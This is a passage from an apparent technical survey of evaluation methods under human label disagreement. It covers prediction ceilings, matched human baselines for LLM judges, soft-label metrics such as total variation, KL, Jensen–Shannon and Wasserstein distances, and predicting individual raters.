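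This ceiling applies to predictions of an average, and on a contested item the average may be a score that nobody gave. If half the raters give a joke 1 out of 5 for offensiveness and half give it 5, the correct prediction is 3. The ceiling also cannot reveal a bias that the whole panel shares.

For categories, the limit can be calculated item by item. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, considers a model whose answer counts as right if it matches one randomly chosen rater. If pₖ is the share of the population that would choose label k, the lowest possible error rate on the item is

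e* = 1 − (the largest pₖ)

This is 40% for the 60/40 item. If one knows only the entropy H of the labels, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a weaker limit. With K labels, the error rate e has to satisfy

H ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a two-way split with shares e and 1 − e. For two labels, the two limits are the same. For an item on which the population splits 62/25/13, H is 1.31 bits, and Fano's inequality requires an error rate of at least about 36%. The exact minimum is 38%.

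Both limits apply to agreement with a random rater. Inoshita warns against using them for scores against a majority label or a soft label, which have their own limits. Even the limit for a random rater is hard to estimate, because nobody knows the population's true shares. Three raters drawn from a population split 60/40 often agree by chance, and the largest share in such a panel averages 76%. Treating that average as the population's majority share would give a minimum error rate of 24% instead of 40%.

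Inoshita tested how much this matters on GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts with about 3.4 raters each. With the labels grouped into seven categories, the estimated minimum error rate was 26% or 39%, depending on the statistical method. A widely used model had an error rate of 39%, so it could still improve a great deal under the first estimate but not at all under the second. After allowing for careless labels as well, Inoshita estimated that between 38% and 103% of the model's errors were unavoidable.

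A figure above 100% would mean the model had beaten the best possible predictor, so Inoshita treats it as a sign of a faulty estimate or leaked test labels. The only claim about saturation that held under all the methods was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable. Those errors are unavoidable only for a model that predicts these raters' labels, in these categories, from the text alone. Someone who knew the writer might identify the writer's feelings more accurately.

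A ceiling shows how well an ideal model could do, which differs from how well a person does. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, use a separate reference line for each. They asked 304 people and 16 language models how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has features such as "a defined jawline". The line for people is the average correlation between one rater's scores and the mean of everyone else's. The line for an ideal model approximates the highest correlation it could reach with people's average scores. A model between the two lines predicts the group's averages better than a typical person does but can still improve.

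### When AI judges seem to beat people

Studies often lack a human score that is comparable to the model's. In *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), an automatic evaluator checks whether generated images respect instructions such as "a non-red cup". Its kappa against the majority of three human raters was 0.72. The human kappa was 0.66, but it came from scoring each rater against the other two. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that evaluators can exceed the human figure because they are scored against a less noisy answer key.

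A model can appear to outperform people when it is scored against their majority answer, but not when it is compared with each person separately. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge scored the same 168 images. The judge's kappa against the majority was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two people. Its kappa against each person separately was between 0.53 and 0.58, within the range for pairs of people, which averaged 0.53. The judge had a large lead only when the noise in people's individual scores was averaged out.

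In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that such leads occur mainly on contested items. They had the language model Claude 3 Sonnet label items from datasets that included SNLI and MNLI 20 times each, and took its most common answer for each item. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for one part of MNLI.

| Raters who gave the most common label | Share of items | Agreement among people | Judge's agreement with the majority label |
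|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 of 5 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 5 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 3 of 5 or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the judge seems to match people, but it does much worse than people on items where they are unanimous and much better on items where they are divided. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that the overall figure is misleading, because a judge that approximated the majority would also do so on the unanimous items.

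As with UPHELD, however, the human figures largely follow from how the items were sorted. The judge's lead also depends on comparing raters with one another but the judge with the majority. In the most contested group, the judge matched the majority label on 61% of the items and the average rater matched it on 60%, although the raters had the advantage that their own votes counted toward the majority.

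Elangovan and colleagues also ran a simulation with a judge that answers at random. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, they agree with each other 0% of the time, but any third answer, even a coin toss, matches one of them. A random judge can therefore seem to outperform people if enough of the items are contested. The judge in the experiment was not random, since its repeated answers were almost identical, with an alpha of 0.93 or more. This consistency shows that it had a fixed answer to the contested items, but not that its answer was better.

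### A matched human baseline

To find out how much of such a lead is real, one needs a person whom researchers score in the same way as the judge. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made this comparison for three tasks from software engineering:

- 1,163 short summaries of computer code, each with three human ratings from 1 to 5 for the adequacy of the content, conciseness and fluency.
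- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people rated from 0 to 4 how well each message explained what had changed and why.
- 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability.

For each task, He and colleagues used the AI judge that did best in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They sorted the items by how much the human raters agreed. A summary was contested if all three ratings differed, which was true of 3% to 12% of summaries, depending on which quality people rated. A commit message was contested if its highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart, which was true of 45% to 50% of messages.

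Their first measure is the *raw gap*, the one that earlier studies had used:

raw gap = (agreement among individual raters) − (agreement between the judge and the panel's median)

Here too, the judge has an easier target than the people do. The *matched gap* gives them a similar target:

matched gap = (agreement between a held-out rater and the median of the others) − (agreement between the judge and the panel's median)

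He and colleagues hold out each rater in turn and pool the results. All the agreement figures are Krippendorff's alphas. A negative gap means the judge is ahead. The table reverses the sign to show the judges' leads on the contested items where they did best.

| | Summaries of Java code, content | Summaries of Python code, content | Commit messages, "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the panel's median | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
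| Individual raters with one another | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.40 |
| Held-out rater with the median of the others | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.57 |
| Judge's raw lead | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Judge's matched lead | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

On commit messages, most of GPT-4's lead over people came from being scored against an easier target. When people were scored against a similar target, the lead shrank from 0.24 to 0.06, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

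Matching made no difference to the summaries, which had only three raters, so the "median of the others" was the midpoint between two ratings that were already known to differ. The matched gap also doesn't solve a second problem, which is that He and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which items were contested and to measure how well people agreed on them. Anyone whose ratings helped select the items will appear to agree poorly with the rest, while the judge had no part in the selection.

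With six raters per commit message, He and colleagues could run a *split-panel control*, in which three raters determine which messages are contested and the other three provide the human baseline and the median for scoring the judge. Across the 20 ways to choose the first three, GPT-4's lead averaged only 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small but significant advantage when they compared it with each rater separately, without using a median or splitting the panel. Its average agreement with a rater was 0.07 higher than the average agreement between two raters.

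Three raters are too few to split, so for the summaries He and colleagues removed one rater, called a summary contested if the other two disagreed, and scored the removed rater against those two as if that rater were the AI judge. They repeated this for all three sets of ratings. The removed raters led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and by 0.39 on summaries of Python code, about as much as GPT-4-turbo had. When GPT-4-turbo was scored against the same pairs of raters on the same summaries, it led by only 0.26 on Java and 0.30 on Python.

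The removed rater came from the same panel, so that person cannot have been systematically better than the panel's members. The rater's lead therefore came from how the items were selected, and GPT-4-turbo's lead may have too. GPT-4-turbo may still have judged the contested summaries well, but its lead is not evidence that it judged them better than people did. Only 23 Java summaries and 68 Python summaries were contested.

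Over all items, every judge scored below the matched human baseline. The shortfall was 0.11 to 0.30 for summaries, 0.24 for what a commit message said had changed, and 0.03 for the reason it gave. On readability, Mistral Large had a raw lead of 0.05 but scored 0.12 below the matched baseline, though that shortfall was not significant.

On unanimous items, selection can instead make people look too good, because a held-out rater is bound to agree with the rest if the researchers keep only items on which everyone agreed. He and colleagues checked for this by selecting commit messages on which five raters were unanimous and comparing the sixth rater with them. The sixth rater's agreement with the others was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still did significantly worse, so selection alone doesn't explain its shortfall on clear items.

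### Newer judges

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They also tested CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two methods that combine several verdicts from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. Each of the five agreed with the panel's median better than the original judge did in at most four of nine comparisons.

| All items | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Held-out person |
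|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, "why" | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The newer models also fell short on summaries whose content all three raters had scored the same, where their agreement with the raters (alpha) was between 0.52 and 0.68. Disagreement among the raters cannot explain these low scores. The models may lack skill, but the prompts and the measure may also have lowered the scores. He and colleagues reused prompts from the original studies, which had each picked the judge that did best with them, so the prompts may suit those judges better than the newer models. Alpha also falls when a judge ranks summaries as people do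 but scores each one a point lower.

The two combined methods did better on some qualities. Both scored above the human baseline for readability (0.52 and 0.46). CodeVisionary roughly matched the baseline for conciseness, but SE-Jury did worse than chance. The judge that comes closest to people therefore depends on the task, and a newer model is not necessarily a safer choice.

To rank judges by a single number, He and colleagues propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement*. It measures how far a judge's ratings are from those of individual people, on a scale where 0 is a random scorer's average distance from people and 1 is the average distance between two people. Each item's weight is the difference between these two distances, or zero if people are further from each other than a random scorer is from them.

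For example, suppose that a random scorer picks each score from 1 to 5 equally often, and that three people rate three items.

| Ratings | Average distance between people | Random scorer's distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 |

A judge that gives the first two items a 4 is at an average distance of 1 from the raters on the first and 0.33 on the second. It improves on the random scorer by 1 on both, while people improve on it by 2 and 0.67. The judge's score is

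(2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60

The third item has no effect on the score, whatever the judge answers. In the real data, contested commit messages made up 50% of the items for "why" but only 17% of the weight. The score therefore mostly measures how well a judge does on clear items rather than disputed ones.

It is also not a true ceiling, despite its name. A judge that gave each item its median rating (5 and 4) would score 1.05, because the median is closer on average to the raters' scores than those scores are to one another. CodeVisionary reached 1.13 on readability. He and colleagues caution that a score above 1 means only that a judge is closer to the individual ratings than people are, not that it judges the code better.

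## Scoring against the spread of human answers

A majority label records which answer won the vote but not by how much. A model that disagrees with the majority loses the same point whether raters split 95/5 or 60/40. Researchers can instead score models against the soft label, which is the share of raters who gave each answer, in two ways. *Proportional credit* gives a model's single answer a score equal to the share of raters who chose it. *Distributional scoring* measures how far the soft label is from the probability the model gives each possible answer, or from how often the model gives each answer when asked repeatedly. Papers call both methods "soft", although they can rank the same models in opposite orders.

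### Two items and three models

Suppose a test has two yes-or-no items, and 95% of raters answer "yes" to the first and 60% to the second. The *majority model* always answers "yes". The *matching model* answers "yes" as often as the raters do, 95% of the time on the first item and 60% on the second. The *coin-flip model* answers "yes" half the time on both.

If a share p of raters answer "yes" and a model answers "yes" with probability q, its expected proportional credit is

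qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The majority model scores 0.95 on one item and 0.60 on the other, an average of 0.775. The matching model scores 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 on the first and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on the second, an average of 0.7125.

The simplest distributional measure is total variation distance. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) defines it as the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, which works out as

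TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of raters who gave answer k and qₖ is the model's probability for it. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. With only two answers, it is the absolute difference between pₖ and qₖ for either answer.

| | Majority model | Matching model | Coin-flip model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" on the two items | 100%, 100% | 95%, 60% | 50%, 50% |
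| Proportional credit (higher is better) | 0.775 | 0.7125 | 0.50 |
| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0 | 0.275 |

The majority model scores highest on proportional credit, and the matching model scores best on distance. When most raters answer "yes", proportional credit rises linearly with q, so a model scores highest by always giving the majority's answer. Proportional credit is the chance of matching a randomly chosen rater, so the majority model again scores higher than a new person, who would average 0.7125. Nakamura and colleagues in effect estimated proportional credit when they measured how often a model matched a held-out student.

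Proportional credit still has an advantage over a majority key because the penalty reflects how unusual the answer is. A model that answers "no" instead of "yes" scores 0.90 lower on the 95/5 item but only 0.20 lower on the 60/40 item.

The coin-flip model comes last on both measures, but on the 60/40 item its distance is 0.10, compared with 0.40 for the majority model. A distributional test made up only of contested items therefore favours a model that answers 50/50 to everything.

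Soft accuracy and proportional credit share the name "soft" because they give the same score when a model puts all its probability on one answer. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) defines *soft accuracy* as the overlap between the model's distribution and the raters', Σₖ min(pₖ, qₖ), which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. For a model that puts all its probability on one answer, both measures equal the share of raters who gave that answer. The majority model therefore scores 0.775 on both, while the matching model scores 1 by soft accuracy and 0.7125 by proportional credit.

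### The model's error and the raters' dispute

A model's loss on a contested item can be split into a part that better predictions would remove and a part that they would not. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability q, and researchers compare this with the vote of one random rater, y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared difference (q − y)². Since the rater answers "yes" with probability p, the expected score is

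p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term, (q − p)², is the model's error, and it is zero when the model predicts the human share exactly. The second term, p(1 − p), depends only on how much the raters disagree. The table shows averages for the two items.

| | Model's error | Raters' dispute | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority model | 0.081 | 0.144 | 0.225 |
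| Matching model | 0 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Coin-flip model | 0.106 | 0.144 | 0.250 |

The matching model makes no error on either item, yet its expected loss is 0.0475 on the 95/5 item and 0.24 on the 60/40 item. A researcher who saw only the total loss could conclude that the model was five times worse on the contested item.

A model that sees only the item cannot remove the second term, but one that also knows which rater's answer it has to predict may be able to. The term also combines disagreement from slips, unclear instructions and differing values.

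If researchers compare q with the soft label of a panel of n raters instead of with one vote, the expected squared distance is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

For five raters and a 60/40 item, the second term falls from 0.24 to 0.048. The best prediction is still q = p for any panel size, but this does not hold for total variation distance. On the 95/5 item, the majority model's average distance from the soft label of five raters is 0.05, while the matching model's is 0.077, because five votes cannot split 95/5. With small panels, total variation distance can therefore reward overconfidence on clear items.

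### Other measures of distance

Many papers use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / qₖ)

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that the expected log loss, another standard penalty for wrong predictions, equals the entropy of the raters' votes plus the KL divergence of the model's prediction from those votes. The KL divergence corresponds to the model's error in the Brier score. On a 60/40 item, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and no prediction can bring the expected loss below that.

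KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few overconfident predictions can dominate an average score. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 99% on the 60/40 item, the divergence is 1.70 bits. At 99.9% it is 3.02 bits, and at 100% it is infinite. Over the same range, total variation distance rises only from 0.39 to 0.40.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, m:

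JS = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, lies between 0 and 1, but it can make poor predictions look good. If raters split 50/50 and a model predicts 20/80, the divergence is only 0.07. Papers often report 1 minus the divergence, which is 0.93 here, while soft accuracy is 0.70. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that 1 minus the divergence is never lower than soft accuracy.

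The choice of measure can also change how imperfect models rank. The majority model scores better than the coin-flip model on total variation distance and the Brier score, but worse on KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| | Majority model | Matching model | Coin-flip model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (bits) | infinite | 0 | 0.37 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.131 | 0 | 0.106 |
| Entropy correlation | undefined | 1 | undefined |

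Entropy correlation, in the last row, measures whether a model is most uncertain on the items that people dispute most. Researchers compute the entropy of the votes and of the model's probabilities on each item, then correlate the two across items. Two entries are undefined because a model that is equally uncertain on every item has no entropy correlation. However, the measure ignores which answer people prefer, so a model that predicts 5% "yes" on the 95/5 item and 40% on the 60/40 item has a perfect entropy correlation even though it picks the minority answer both times.

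Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use a similar correlation based on p(1 − p), the dispute term of the Brier score. In their example, 33% of raters choose a label on one item and 40% on another. A model that predicts 40% and 33% is closer on average than one that predicts 15% and 40%, but only the second model's predictions rank the two items correctly by how contested they are. The paper therefore reports both a distance and a correlation.

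Rating scales need a measure that accounts for the order of the answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that included such ratings. In one item, four people rated how sarcastic it was to answer "hi" to someone's "hi!", on a scale from 1 to 6. Their ratings were 1, 1, 2 and 3. Total variation distance is 1 both for a model that predicts only 4s and for one that predicts only 6s. Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps along the scale that the predictions would have to move to match the ratings, which is 2.25 for the 4s and 4.25 for the 6s.

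Wasserstein distance assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large. Its maximum also depends on the scale, and is 5 for ratings from 1 to 6 but 10 for ratings from −5 to 5. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) therefore divides the distance by its maximum. The measure can also penalize compromises too lightly. For a joke that half the raters score 1 and half score 5, predicting only 3s gives a distance of 2, the same as predicting only 1s.

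### A test against lawyers' preferences

Because of these differences, accuracy and divergence ranked models differently on ChaosNLI. Kurniawan and colleagues compared six measures and 14 training methods, using six datasets on subjects such as hate speech, misogyny, language inference and legal problems. Two simple methods did best: treating every vote as a separate training example, and training on soft labels. Both beat training on majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure.

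Kurniawan and colleagues tested which measure best fits expert judgement, using texts in which people had described their legal problems to an Australian charity. Practising lawyers had already marked which of 33 areas of law applied to each text. In the test, 18 lawyers compared two models' predictions for a text and chose the more accurate one, both, or neither. The researchers used about 1,200 such choices to calculate a score for each of 13 training methods. The table shows how strongly these scores correlated with each measure, for a small model (RoBERTa) and a larger one (Llama 3). Soft F1 is the counterpart of soft accuracy for texts that can have several labels.

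| Measure | RoBERTa | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 1 minus Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both soft F1 and the Jensen–Shannon score, but emphasizing soft F1 because it is easier to interpret. On the legal texts, RoBERTa trained on majority labels had a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.985, which looks almost perfect, but a soft F1 of only 0.645.

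The lawyers' choices give limited support to this advice. For RoBERTa, ordinary F1 matched their choices about as well as soft F1 did, and for Llama 3 none of the correlations was statistically significant. Each lawyer chose the prediction that seemed more accurate, which may not be the one that best matches the spread of lawyers' opinions. Entropy correlation may have matched their choices poorly partly because nobody asked the lawyers which texts their colleagues would dispute.

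### How many votes are enough

A soft label from three raters can take only a few values, so distributional methods need more votes per item than a majority key does. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* reports that how many more depends on the measure. Kohli trained a language model on ChaosNLI soft labels made from 3 to 100 votes per item, and scored it on other items against all 100 votes. The table shows how much of the full improvement each number of votes achieved, where 0% is the result of training on majority labels and 100% is that of training on all 100 votes.

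| Votes per training item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence levels off at about 10 votes per item, while entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mainly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. The same pattern appeared in a dataset of conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Three votes were enough for 90% of the improvement in KL divergence there, but only 62% of that in entropy correlation.

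These figures concern the training data, but test data have a similar problem. The entropy of three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes, compared with 0.85 for 20 votes. If a test has three votes per item, even a model that predicts the population's true shares exactly will have a low entropy correlation with those votes.

Kohli also found that a model can improve its KL divergence by being less confident on every item, without learning which items people dispute. Label smoothing takes the same amount of probability from the majority label on every item and spreads it evenly over all the labels. At best, this reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, but the entropy correlation never rose above 0.49. Training on soft labels gave a KL divergence of 0.136 and an entropy correlation of 0.64.

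However, the model trained on majority labels did better on the standard test of whether a model's confidence is justified, with a calibration error of 0.036 compared with 0.098 for the model trained on soft labels. This test treats the majority label as correct, so if 62% of raters choose an answer and a model gives it a probability of 62%, the model counts as underconfident.

### Predicting individual raters

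A model can predict the spread of answers correctly and still be wrong about who gave which answer. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo answer "yes" and Dev and Eva answer "no". A model that predicts "yes" for Cleo, Dev and Eva and "no" for Ann and Ben gets the three-to-two split right, but it is wrong about four of the five raters.

LeWiDi-2025, the competition with the sarcasm item, scored the two abilities separately. Systems predicted the soft label of each item in one task and the label each rater gave in the other. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table compares the best result in each task with a baseline that always predicts the most common distribution or label in the training data. Lower scores are better.

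| Dataset | Raters | Soft label: best system | Soft label: baseline | Individual labels: best system | Individual labels: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Language inference | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

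The soft-label scores are Wasserstein distances for the two rating scales and Manhattan distances for irony and inference. For irony, the Manhattan distance is twice the total variation distance. The individual-label scores are error rates for irony and inference, and average errors as a share of the whole scale for the two rating scales. Earlier rounds of the competition used cross-entropy, a form of log loss, but the organisers dropped it after research showed that it can behave counterintuitively.

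The systems learned the habits of the four people who labeled the inference items far better than those of the hundreds who labeled the irony items. On inference, the best system reduced the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%. On irony, the best system reduced it only from 31.6% to 28.9%, and only one team did significantly better than the baseline. The inference labels, taken from VariErr NLI, and the paraphrase labels came with written reasons, which the best systems used.

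The three teams that ranked highest overall predicted each rater's label, then combined these predictions into a soft label. Knowing the raters seems to help predict the spread, although the teams' systems also differed in other ways. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results do not measure how well the systems would predict the labels of new raters.

In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how the team that came second showed language models ten of a rater's earlier labels and asked for the next one. The models picked up personal habits. For example, they often predicted 0 for a paraphrase rater who often used that score, but never for two others who rarely used it. They were worse at noticing hidden disagreement, and often predicted that everyone would agree on items that looked simple. In one exchange, a post recalls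 a time when India still used half annas and silver rupees, and more than half the raters found the reply, "How old are you?", ironic.

People with unusual opinions are harder to predict. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 methods of predicting individual ratings on 46 datasets. They found significantly larger prediction errors for people who disagreed more often with others on the same texts. The number of texts a person had labelled made no significant difference.

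Lowmanstone and colleagues see a risk that such systems serve people with popular opinions better. Their results are correlational, and careless raters would also disagree with others and be hard to predict. But a good average score across individual raters does not guarantee good predictions for a minority.

### Language models as predictors of disagreement

Ni and colleagues tested whether language models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters could predict disagreement about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They asked each model what share of raters would choose a label, and also asked it ten times which label was most likely and counted the answers. The stated shares were closer to the human shares than the counted ones were in 92.5% of 120 comparisons on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on contested items.

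The prompt asked for the most likely label, so a model that followed it perfectly would give the majority answer all ten times. This is therefore not a fair test of whether a model's repeated answers can reproduce the spread of human answers.

On contested items, the models also did worse than a constant prediction of 50% would have. Ni and colleagues had selected items on which the minority made up between a third and half of the panel, so the constant prediction would have been off by at most 0.17. The models' stated shares were off by 0.19 to 0.29, averaged over models of different sizes.

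On randomly chosen items, where a constant prediction cannot identify the contested ones, the average correlation between predicted and actual disagreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.42. The models could therefore predict to some extent what people would dispute, but often not well. On most of the datasets, small models trained on thousands of human labels did better than the best large model. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) states its conclusion about judgements of emotion in its title.

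Training a model to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did not help on contested items. Models with this training beat comparable models without it in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Ni and colleagues read some of the answers on which the two types differed and found that the reasoning models usually answered as if all raters would apply the guidelines in the same way. The largest of these models, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, so newer models may do better.

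Such distances should be compared with the distance between two groups of people, because a second panel would not match the first exactly either. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the total variation distance between GPT-5's labels and the human labels was 0.57 for detailed categories and 0.33 for broad ones. Between two groups of human raters, it was 0.45 for detailed categories and 0.19 for broad ones. GPT-5 therefore did worse than people, but a model that did as well as another group of raters would still have a distance of 0.45 on the detailed categories. The human distances are probably somewhat too high, because splitting the raters into two groups makes each group's soft labels noisier.

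### Repeated answers are not a population

Some researchers ask one model the same question many times and treat the answers as if they came from many people. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show why this fails. When they told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability, it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts.

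The same happened with real opinions. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from American opinion surveys and told it to answer as people of various ages, races, incomes and parties. They repeated a subset of the combinations of person and question 50 times, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of them. When they pooled the answers of 100 imagined people per question, the total variation distance from the survey results was 0.46. The distance fell to 0.22 when they asked the model directly how the public had answered.

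The researchers traced much of the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. On a set of simple sampling tasks, the open model Qwen2.5 had an average distance of 0.20 before this training and 0.54 after. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, helped little. Varying the question's wording and the order of the options between attempts reduced the distance on the survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36.

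Distributional scoring can avoid the problem because it needs only a prediction of the human shares, which a model can output directly. But a model that correctly predicts a 60/40 split may still give every user the majority's answer. To test whether a model's answers reflect the range of human opinion, researchers have to score its repeated answers rather than its predicted shares.

### When the votes contain errors

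A soft label includes mistakes as well as opinions. If everyone who reads an item carefully would answer "yes", but one rater in ten answers at random, about 5% of the votes will be "no". The 95/5 item in the example could be such an item. The majority model would then be right to give "yes" a probability of 100%, and the matching model would get its perfect score by also predicting the careless votes.

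The damage depends on the measure. The majority model's total variation distance on this item is only 0.05 and its Brier error is 0.0025, but its KL divergence is infinite. Researchers can also remove some errors before they compute soft labels, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did by asking raters to check their own labels.

New votes can also correct the original labels, so it is hard to isolate the benefit of soft labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. The new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on about 33% of the images in a set of ambiguous, model-generated digits.

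A model trained on the new soft labels could therefore improve simply because more of its labels were right. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues also trained models on the new majority labels alone. They found that soft labels still raised accuracy somewhat, but mainly brought the models' probabilities closer to the human shares on difficult images.

### Predicting opinion and knowing the truth

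Singh and colleagues go further, arguing that when data are truly ambiguous, "the annotation distribution *is* the ground truth". In their experiments on language inference, politeness and images, training on soft labels reduced KL divergence by 32% on average, without lowering accuracy.

These results show that soft labels help a model predict votes, but they cannot show that the votes are the truth, because Singh and colleagues also judged the predictions against the votes. Their claim holds for questions about what a population thinks, such as how polite readers find an email, as long as the panel represents that population. If a question has a factual answer, predicting the share of votes each option gets is a different ability from knowing which option is correct.

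In the Philadelphia example, 60% of people wrongly answer "yes". A model that answers "no" with certainty is right, but it earns 0.40 in proportional credit and has a total variation distance of 0.60. A model that answers "yes" with certainty is wrong, but it earns 0.60 and has a distance of 0.40.

Researchers can avoid penalising knowledge in this way by asking the model both what the answer is and what share of people would give each answer, then scoring the two responses separately. A well-informed model would answer "no" to the question about Philadelphia and predict that most people would answer "yes". Researchers should score only the prediction against the soft label.

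## Accepting several answers or setting disputed items apart

Majority labels and soft labels both come from votes, and a vote allows each rater only one answer. A rater who thinks that "Nice one, genius" could reasonably count as an insult or as a joke still has to pick one. That vote is then recorded the same way as a vote from a rater who finds the other answer plainly wrong.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what researchers lose this way. They compare a *forced choice*, in which a rater selects one option, with a *response set*, in which the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", and both.

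Suppose two panels of 100 raters judge whether the reply is an insult, and on each panel 60 answer "yes" and 40 answer "no". On the first panel, each rater accepts only the answer they gave. On the second, every rater accepts both answers. The two soft labels are identical, but 60 raters on the first panel would reject a model's "no", and none on the second would.

### From an opinion to a vote

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes in two steps how an opinion becomes a vote. Each rater has a stable response set, which contains the options that the rater would consistently accept when working carefully. Inattention can turn this into a different observed response set, from which the rater then picks one option. In matrix notation,

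O = F(Eθ)

Here θ lists the share of raters with each stable response set. E gives the probability that each stable set turns into each observed set, and F gives the probability that a rater with a given observed set votes for each option. O is the soft label.

For example, suppose all 100 raters would accept both answers after careful thought, but 30 overlook the friendly reading and accept only "yes". The other 70 accept both, and when they have to choose, 30 say "yes" and 40 say "no". The vote is 60 to 40 for "yes", although all 100 would agree on reflection. Asking for response sets would show that 70 raters accept both answers, but not that the other 30 overlooked a reading.

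Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no errors, researchers can recover the response sets from the votes only if the task has a separate option for each possible set. A yes-or-no question meets this condition if raters also have a "maybe" option and are told to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

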